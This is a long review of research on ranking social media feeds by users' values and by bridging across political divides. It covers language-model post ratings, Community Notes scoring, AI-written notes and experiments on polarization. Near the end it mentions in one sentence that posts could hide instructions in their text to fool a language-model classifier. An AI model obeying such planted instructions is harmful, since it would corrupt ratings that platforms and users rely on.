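In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) started from a measure that political scientists already used in surveys. It covers eight anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how much each post would promote each attitude in its audience, then added up the eight ratings. They gave GPT-4 the same coding rules. On 200 posts held out for testing, the model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals.

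The ratings for individual attitudes were less reliable. The human coders gave 99% of the test posts the lowest score for support for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 agreed on only 72.5% of posts, so it must have given a higher score to at least a quarter. This is probably largely because GPT-4 was prompted to give a middle score to posts that contained name-calling or exaggeration, even if they supported nothing undemocratic. The ranking may therefore work partly by moving rude posts down.

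The researchers first used the human ratings to test whether such a ranking affects readers. They assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six political feeds or to no feed, and asked those with a feed to read 60 posts. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares dislike of the other party with its level among people who read a feed ranked by engagement.

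| Feed | Difference in dislike (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts ranked lower | −5.0 | Yes |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 | Yes |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 | No |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 | No |

Ranking the posts lower removed about three-fifths of the gap between the engagement feed and no feed at all. Showing the newest posts first removed almost as much of it and didn't require rating any posts. The warnings also made people more worried about free speech. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

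Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4's ratings and 558 new participants, and dislike was again lower than in the engagement feed, by 5.5 points (0.25 SD). People spent about the same amount of time on both feeds. However, the engagement feed ranked posts by total interactions, with no personalization, and it contained only politics. The researchers cite estimates that politics makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. They also measured feelings right after a single sitting. A later field experiment tested the idea in people's own feeds.

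### Nineteen values and nineteen sliders

Jia and colleagues chose one goal for everybody and counted its eight parts equally. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users set their own weights, from −1 to 1, for the 19 basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranged these values in a circle, where neighboring values, such as caring and equality, tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on every value. If two posts tied, the one that X had ranked higher stayed ahead.

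The first experiment tested whether people could recognize when a feed had been ranked by a particular value. A browser extension collected posts from the "For You" feeds of 141 American X users, who also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each participant then saw two unlabeled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly, and had to say which contained more of that value. Participants were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 37% of them got all four trials right, compared with an expected 6%.

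Some values were much easier to recognize than others. Participants identified the caring feed about 90% of the time and the freedom of action feed 62% of the time. They identified the feed for avoiding upsetting other people 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

In the second experiment, 250 people adjusted sliders and watched their feed change. They later saw new batches of posts and had to pick out their own ranking. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Moving still more sliders made little further difference. This is a practical problem for the method because most people care about more than one value. Someone who can barely tell whether a feed follows their settings will find it hard to correct those settings.

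Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared X's own order with the feeds of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean was 0.06, so about 53 of every 100 pairs of posts were in the same order in both rankings. They conclude from this that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. I don't think this follows, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. The result does show that ranking by values, as they implemented it, keeps almost none of X's order.

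The weights people chose with the sliders had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, which is better evidence that the sliders captured real preferences. What people wanted in their feed was related to their own values but far from identical to them. Each participant had only one session, so neither experiment tested whether people would keep using such a feed. The method could also only rearrange posts that X had already selected.

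### A library of 78 values

Schwartz's list leaves out some things that people want from social media, such as humor. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) combined six value systems in *Alexandria*, three from the social sciences and three made for social media or recommenders, including the list from the 2022 synthesis by Stray and his coauthors. They started with 145 values, kept the 111 that a reader could identify in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

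The first cut removed "diversity of content" and "control over your recommender" because neither is a property of a single post. Like item-level surveys, the method therefore cannot measure whether a whole feed is balanced.

Alexandria is a browser extension that collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed. A smaller language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values the user has chosen, and the extension reorders the posts in five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's ratings matched people's judgments about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. In interviews, 10 of the 12 people who tried both the full library of values and a single value system preferred the full library.

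In a larger experiment with 257 people, those with the full library adjusted almost half of the 78 values within about ten minutes. They most often raised "knowledge, informativeness", usefulness and wisdom. Spam was among the values they lowered most, but so was collectivism, at 43%. Users can lower values that others consider virtues, so giving them control may not produce a more public-spirited feed.

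People who were given only one value system put an average weight of 0.50 on equality, while those given the full library put 0.07 on it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice replaced equality with more specific values, such as tolerance or compassion. That may be right, but people with ten minutes for 78 sliders may also have paid less attention to each one.

### An editor's target mix

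An institution can set the target instead. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, from July 2026, describes a method for news publishers that needs no language model, because editors have already put every article into a category. The editors decide what share of recommendations each category should have. The system then multiplies an article's predicted probability of a click by its category's target share divided by that category's current share, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

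Suppose crime stories account for 30% of the predicted clicks and opinion pieces for 2%, and the editor wants 20% and 4%. The system multiplies each crime story's probability by two-thirds and each opinion piece's by 2. For one reader, a crime story might drop from 0.06 to 0.04 and an opinion piece rise from 0.015 to 0.03, before rescaling. The crime story still comes first for this reader, though another reader's order might change. The publisher can weaken the shift by mixing the old and new probabilities, and it does not have to retrain the model.

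The researchers tested the method on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Moving the ranking toward the mix of articles that editors had made available slightly improved its ability to predict clicks, but moving it toward equal shares for all categories made the predictions worse. An older method, which builds each list one article at a time to match the target, came much closer to the target in individual readers' lists. The new method is simpler to run, but it mainly brings the average across readers closer to the target. Nobody has yet tested it on a live site. A category is also a crude stand-in for a value, since a publisher could reach its target for political news entirely with gossip about politicians.

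### Would people use the controls?

The people who tried the sliders and Alexandria had agreed to install a browser extension for a study, but few people on ordinary platforms change the settings. Most companies at the 2024 workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues said that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform had increased participation up to tenfold with techniques such as making a control easier to find.

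The clearest evidence on defaults comes from Meta, which let people hide the number of likes on posts. According to an internal document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default, a nearly fiftyfold difference. The second figure also implies that 65% brought the counts back, so many people will use a control when they notice a change they dislike. Neither percentage measures how many people would be better off without like counts.

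Controls that few people use can still improve everyone's feed. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the small X that hides a post. When Facebook used the model's predictions in ranking, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Some people report or hide posts to reduce an opponent's reach, so platforms sometimes limit how much these signals count.

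Companies have recently tried to make controls easier to use by letting people describe what they want in their own words. Meta began testing "Dear Algo" on Threads in New Zealand and Australia in December 2025 and later extended it to the UK and the US, according to PhoneArena's *Threads users in the US can now ask Dear Algo*. Users start a post with "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. The post is public, and other people can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds, according to The Indian Express' *No more menu diving*. A public, temporary request may suit a basketball fan during the playoffs better than somebody who wants to see less about alcohol.

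In October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* mentions similar tools at YouTube and X, and predicts that most people will not use them, or not consistently enough to matter. Reports on these launches give no usage figures. At the 2024 workshop, some participants hoped that an AI assistant would lead more people to use controls, but they also doubted that people who ignore a button would write whole sentences.

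Most of these tools deal with topics, such as podcasts, rather than values. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, is meant to give users a closer look at the ranking itself. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) present it as a feed that users can inspect and change.

#### Asking while people scroll

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that controls fail because people have to remember them and leave the feed to use them. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts asks questions while people watch. If somebody watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may offer to create a preference for avoiding video games. It also asks the viewer when it cannot determine whether a video fits an existing preference.

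Compass also acts on the answers. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm learns from the activity. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly. It also hides videos the user wants to avoid.

The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version in which users had to set and update all their preferences on a separate page. Over ten days, the eight people with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the seven with the simpler version made only one refinement between them, an average of 0.14. One of the seven forgot the tool existed. Videos that people had asked for made up 49.3% of the Compass feeds and 20.3% of the simpler version's feeds.

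Much of that second difference probably comes from automation. Compass simulated viewing about 21 times per person, compared with six in the other group, so we can't tell from the study how much the extra reflection contributed. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. The researchers recruited the 15 participants, mostly young adults, through personal connections and paid them $80 each. Still, the difference in refinements is so large that asking people at the right moment looks more promising than adding sliders to a settings page.

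### What does a high score for caring mean?

Even a user who sets the weights carefully depends on the ratings, which measure the values a post expresses rather than its effect on readers. Someone may raise the weight on caring because they enjoy reading about kindness, or because they hope that reading about it will make them kinder. The ratings can help them find posts about kindness, but don't measure whether those posts make readers kinder. An angry post about the treatment of refugees can express a strong concern for equality and leave its readers furious with the other party. A feed full of other people's achievements might inspire one reader and make another envious.

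Jia and colleagues dealt with this better than the later studies because they rated posts by the attitudes the posts were likely to promote, then measured one of those attitudes in readers. Even so, the feeds changed readers' dislike of the other party but not their support for undemocratic practices, and the ratings covered both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a caring feed, but not whether it made them more caring.

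Researchers do not agree on what it means to express a value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give a post that contradicts a value a score of 0, the same as an unrelated post. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses a scheme in which a sentence that violates a value still expresses it, and annotators record separately whether the sentence is for or against the value. A post mocking humility would get 0 under the first scheme and could get a high score under the second.

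Ordinary readers also disagree. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans on the definitions of the 19 values, then had them rate those values in 5,211 posts from X. The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched those from other sources.

| Compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
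| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement, because most scores are zero and a small change can move a value many places up or down the list. But the disagreement is still large enough to change a feed. For caring, one person's rating differed from the mean of the others by 1.6 points on average. With a weight of 0.5 on achievement, Post A in the opening example leads Post B by 4 to 3.5, so a typical disagreement about how caring Post A is would reverse the order.

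For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see humility or a concern for nature in posts. Adjusting the model to each person helped men and Republicans more than others, which suggests that the shared ratings had fitted them less well. These doubts also apply to the 2026 finding that X promotes posts at odds with its users' values, since that study also relied on a language model's ratings.

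The people who build a classifier add their own judgments. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues themselves chose the definitions and rated the two example posts in the prompt. They warn that language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries, and that this bias is hard to detect in the models' ratings because no objectively correct ratings exist. Jia and colleagues point out that a model may miss anti-democratic posts from a community whose language it misreads. People could also write posts to fool the model, for example by hiding instructions in the text.

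Individual ratings would help with some of this. Epstein and colleagues needed only 25 calibration questions per person, and users who set their own weights presumably want "caring" to match their own definition. A publisher or regulator that sets weights for everybody cannot use a different definition for each reader, so it would have to decide whose interpretation of a post counts, as well as which values to promote.

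## What is bridging-based ranking, and what does it select?

Bridging-based ranking favors items that people who usually disagree with each other approve of, which avoids part of the decision about which values to promote. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call a system bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They don't want to move everyone to the political center or end conflict. A reader can approve of a post without agreeing with it, for example because it argues fairly for the other side.

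### Approval, predicted approval and tone

The most direct method is to count approval from different groups. Polis, open-source software that Taiwan has used for public consultations, groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and highlights the comments with the most support across groups. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the nonprofit social network Sparkable gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics.

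A system can also predict approval before anyone votes. In one arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues had a language model judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A browser extension then replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on those topics that passed this test.

Two other arms used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, to score posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of them also subtracted scores for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.

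These methods can give the same post different scores. A compassionate, well-reasoned post about abortion could score high with the classifiers and still please only one side. Counting real approval avoids this problem and works in any language, but it needs many ratings from people whose past disagreements the system has recorded. A language model can rate a new post immediately, but its prediction of how the average Republican would react may be wrong.

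Bridging-based ranking is different from showing people more opposing views, though the two are easily confused. In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos with a different opinion on subjects the user enjoys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts this as bridging, but Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that the approach works, because some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to opponents' posts can make relations worse.

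### How Community Notes scores a note

Most of the evidence comes from X's Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system selects notes rather than ordering a feed, so its results are only indirect evidence about bridging feeds.

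The core model predicts every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model starts with arbitrary viewpoints and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. It has no labels for who is on the left or the right, but raters who judge notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. X then scores each note by its helpfulness term alone, which leaves out whatever support the viewpoints explain.

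Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have −1, and set the overall mean and everyone's leniency to zero. (A real rater cannot give 0.8, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Note | Rating from the eight | Rating from the two | Average | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

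For note A, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 1, and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal 0, so both are 0.5. Notes A and B have the same average rating, but B has the higher score because both sides like it. Note C has a quarter as many supporters as A but the same score, so the larger side has no advantage.

The real model also uses regularization, a penalty on numbers far from zero that limits how much a few ratings can affect the results. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model with X's settings, which multiply the square of each helpfulness term by 0.15 and the square of each viewpoint by only 0.03. The model therefore attributes support to viewpoint where the ratings allow it. Suppose only the eight raters at +1 have seen a note, and all of them rate it 1. Helpfulness and viewpoint must then add up to about 1, but the ratings don't determine how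 much comes from each. The split with the smallest penalty is about 0.17 for helpfulness and 0.83 for viewpoint, so unanimous support from one side produces a low score.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X normally shows a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. Notes A and B would both pass in the simplified example, but the real model also subtracts the overall mean. If that mean were 0.2, A would drop to 0.3 and B to 0.6, so only B would pass. X also requires at least five ratings and excludes notes with a very one-sided viewpoint. According to X's documentation from March 2025, X also waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and can wait up to three hours if another model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status.

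### Does agreement across groups identify better content?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis that Facebook did in 2020 while looking for better ways to rank comments. Comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with a politically uniform one. They contained more helpful and respectful language, and people engaged less with bullying. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had built similar measures. In the first evaluation of Birdwatch's bridging algorithm, in 2022, Twitter's own researchers found that the notes it favored scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information.

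Until February 28, 2022, Twitter showed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. It then switched to bridging. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from the eight months before the switch with notes from the seven months after it. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes. The average score was higher after the switch (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

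Contributors also became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. A banner had told them that the majority would no longer decide, so they may have changed how they rated. The pattern held among people who were active in both periods, but the program was growing and changing in other ways, so the study cannot show that the algorithm caused the shift.

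The formula does not check facts, so an inaccurate note can be rated helpful if raters from different sides share the same mistake. Bertani and colleagues cite early research in which notes were about as accurate as professional fact-checks. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, makes the more cautious claim that helpful notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains.

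### Most notes never appear

According to Selvam and colleagues, X had rated 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 as helpful and 4.0% as not helpful. The remaining 88.1% still needed more ratings. Some had too few raters, and others had plenty of support but only from one side. Andreou and Sirivianos counted only notes with at least five ratings and found a publication rate of 10.85% in June 2026. The rate varied widely between topics, which they identified by keywords.

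| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Bridging therefore works best on posts that hardly anyone would defend. Low coverage can also mislead readers, because people may assume a post without a note is accurate. Psychologists have found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones more believable.

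Small languages have too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes, which had a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%, about the same as the global rate. Recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

Published notes reduce reposts, but they often arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives a median delay of about six hours, but it counts from when the note was written and includes notes that raters rejected. A few very slow notes can also raise an average far above the median.

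### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI accounts have written notes on X, but people still rate the notes. R Street Institute analyzed the first seven months, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The difference was larger for political notes, where X showed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

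AI notes also made better use of scarce raters, needing 304 ratings for each note that X showed, compared with 908 for human notes. However, the AI accounts chose their own posts, and X lets them write only about posts they consider misleading, whereas people also write notes defending a post. The figures therefore don't show that AI would write better notes on the same posts. The AI notes didn't get a verdict any faster, and raters' most common complaint was that they were unnecessary. The notes often cited Reuters, Snopes and other news and fact-checking organizations, so they still depended on professionals for the original reporting.

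### Community Notes at Meta

Meta replaced its US fact-checking program with a similar system in 2025. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, a note also needs agreement between people who have disagreed in past ratings. Contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count. A published note does not reduce a post's reach. The program has fully launched only in the United States, although Meta is testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

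In the early months of Meta's Community Notes program, more than 70,000 contributors wrote 15,000 notes and Meta published 6% of them, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *Meta Expands Community Notes With User Alerts and Ratings*. A Meta spokesperson later told the news site Indicator that the company labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under US fact-checking. Meta could publish few notes and still label more posts because it can attach one note to many nearly identical posts.

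The number of labels does not show whether they reach the posts that matter most. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Indicator that she worries the most polarizing claims go without notes. Meta's Oversight Board found that delays and the small number of published notes may limit how well Meta's program can deal with misinformation. X publishes its ratings and code, so outsiders can test these concerns on its platform. Meta says it is still working out how to share information about its program.

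### Cat videos and crypto scams

Critics worry that bridging would fill feeds with bland content. Nearly everyone likes cat videos, but promoting them does nothing for political understanding, as Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge. Community Notes has a similar problem. The words "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a handout of cryptocurrency) are typical of the published notes that divide raters least. Warnings about fraud are useful, but they do little to settle political arguments.

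A platform can keep bridging from favoring cat videos by comparing only posts of the same kind. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this when it replaced political posts with other political posts. Such a ranking might still favor empty statements about unity over good arguments, so Ovadya and Thorburn suggest combining bridging with other signals that reward depth.

### Claims that only one side accepts

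A more serious objection is that bridging can hide a true claim because one side rejects it. It can also promote a shared prejudice, since people on the left and the right may both dislike the same minority. Raters may also feel pressure to conform. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a note that scores below −0.05 is classed as not helpful, which can count against its author and the people who supported it.

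The usual reply is that bridging differs from majority rule. Note C in the example shows that a small group on one side of the main divide counts as much as a large group on the other. But this protects a group only if the model can distinguish its viewpoint, and it lets the group block a note but not publish one alone. *Auditing the Auditors* proposes weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority, so that honest dissent would not reduce their influence.

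Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need extra constraints, especially where accurate information matters more than mutual understanding. A feed can add a separate quality score, as YouTube does for news. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Meta's US program, which replaced fact-checking, than to a feed that uses bridging as one of several signals.

### More than one kind of disagreement

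X's model gives each person a single viewpoint number, which corresponds roughly to left and right. But two conservatives may disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. If both find the same note helpful, the model may not count that as bridging a disagreement.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and note. They interpret the second number as trust in institutions. On ratings the model had not seen, adding it reduced the typical prediction error by 6%, while adding a third number reduced it by only another 0.3%. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

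X replies that using one number avoids overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and that it expects to add more numbers as its data grow. X may already have enough data to justify a second number, but adding one would not necessarily lead it to publish more notes. The neglected notes also had low helpfulness scores in the two-number model, so X's current rule would still reject them. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is looser.

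### Coordinated raters

People can also organize to influence the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours but lost it after about a day, though the timing alone doesn't prove the campaign was responsible.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could sometimes create a false appearance of agreement in the core model. X already checked for groups of accounts that rate together, and it has since added other countermeasures. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose that the model also estimate how good each rater's judgments are, instead of giving all raters equal influence after accounting for their viewpoints.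 The change is meant to make manipulation harder and to let the system reach a verdict with fewer ratings, which would also help reduce the backlog.

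## Does changing the ranking change people's attitudes and well-being?

A bridging rule changes which posts people see, but it may not change how they feel about politics or their own lives. To find out, researchers change some people's feeds, leave other people's alone, and survey both groups. Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the other one.

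### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta ran the largest experiments around the 2020 US election. One tested a chronological feed, with more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political ads. Stray and colleagues note in their report on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or various other political attitudes.

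People kept much the same opinions after using a quite different feed for three months. Removing reshares reduced the amount of political news they saw, and the chronological feed showed them more content from untrustworthy sources.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that Meta funded the research and took part in it. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the academics could test only changes Meta had approved. That is a good reason to want independent experiments, but it does not make the results wrong for the changes they tested.

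The choice of ranking changes matters more. A chronological feed stops favoring posts with high predicted engagement, but it doesn't favor anything better. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the results of the team's 2026 experiment most likely differ from Meta's because the team tested different algorithms.

Switching an algorithm off also may not undo the effects it has already had. The participants in 2020 had used engagement-ranked feeds for years, so three months without one may have come too late.

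### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and colleagues tested this possibility on X, without the company's involvement, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology explains that the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could compare people who switched feeds with people who didn't.

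Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased their use of X and made their opinions more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching people in the other direction had no comparable effect.

X's feed algorithm showed people more political posts, especially from activists, and fewer from news organizations, according to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026). It also raised the share of conservative political content for users of different political affiliations. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers had suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect on behavior. The effect lasted in this case because people with the algorithm began to follow conservative activists,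 and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

This could explain why switching the algorithm off in 2020 left people's opinions unchanged. It does not explain the result for affective polarization, because neither switch changed that on X. A simpler explanation may also account for part of the asymmetry. Participants were assigned their new feed at random but had chosen their old one, and those who had avoided the algorithm may have been easier to influence than those who were used to it.

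### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the feed in a more targeted way. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which scored the political posts for the eight anti-democratic attitudes from Jia and colleagues' laboratory study. The extension then reordered the feed based on the scores.

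An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. The extension made no changes for three days, then intervened for seven.

Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed and reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics and raised exposure by 23%. The table shows the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. All scales run from 0 to 100.

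| Outcome | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

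The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, when people described how social media had made them feel over the previous week. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few could have guessed what result the researchers hoped for.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth with about three years of change in American polarization. But the confidence intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero. With this much uncertainty, such an experiment would need a true effect of about 2.8 degrees to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The estimate of 2.1 degrees only just reaches significance, so it may be somewhat too high.

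The two experiments also changed exposure by very different amounts. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the first experiment should have had about four times the effect of the second, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for that. Adding an attack on the other side may also affect feelings more than removing a typical hostile post, which could come from either side.

People whose feeds were less hostile spent slightly less time on X, according to The Decoder's account of the published results. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is still unknown whether the change in attitudes lasts.

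The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues and the earlier research on Facebook and Instagram can both be right, although Science Media Centre Spain presents them as contradictory. Meta's partners changed where posts came from and their order, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose results appeared in March 2026, was larger and longer. The team randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of five rankings, each of which changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

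| Arm | What the extension did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Left the platform's order unchanged | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | 1,391 |
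| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | 1,433 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 |

The numbers add up to 9,709, although the study's reported sample is 9,386. The larger figure counts everyone whose extension supplied data for at least a week, and the smaller one excludes those who had not completed the first survey.

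The two Uprank arms only reordered the posts the platform had selected. They moved a post by about 30% of the batch on average, or 15 places in a batch of 50. The other three arms added posts from outside the platform's selection. For Challenging Stereotypes, GPT-4o searched hundreds of pages, accounts and forums for posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. This arm also looked for posts where the user would probably trust the source but disagree with the message, or distrust the source but agree with the message. Add News matched stories to the subjects already in a person's feed, and drew a quarter of them from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning outlets and half from centrist outlets.

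#### A small drop in polarization

The team had preregistered an analysis combining the five arms, which together lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The index combines a feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On average, participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, and the rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 points.

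Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the 1.5-point change reverses about two and a half years of growth. It is also less than 4% of the gap. People felt slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own, but neither change was statistically significant by itself. The 1.5-point change was significant only at the 10% level, while the change in the full index was significant at the usual 5% level.

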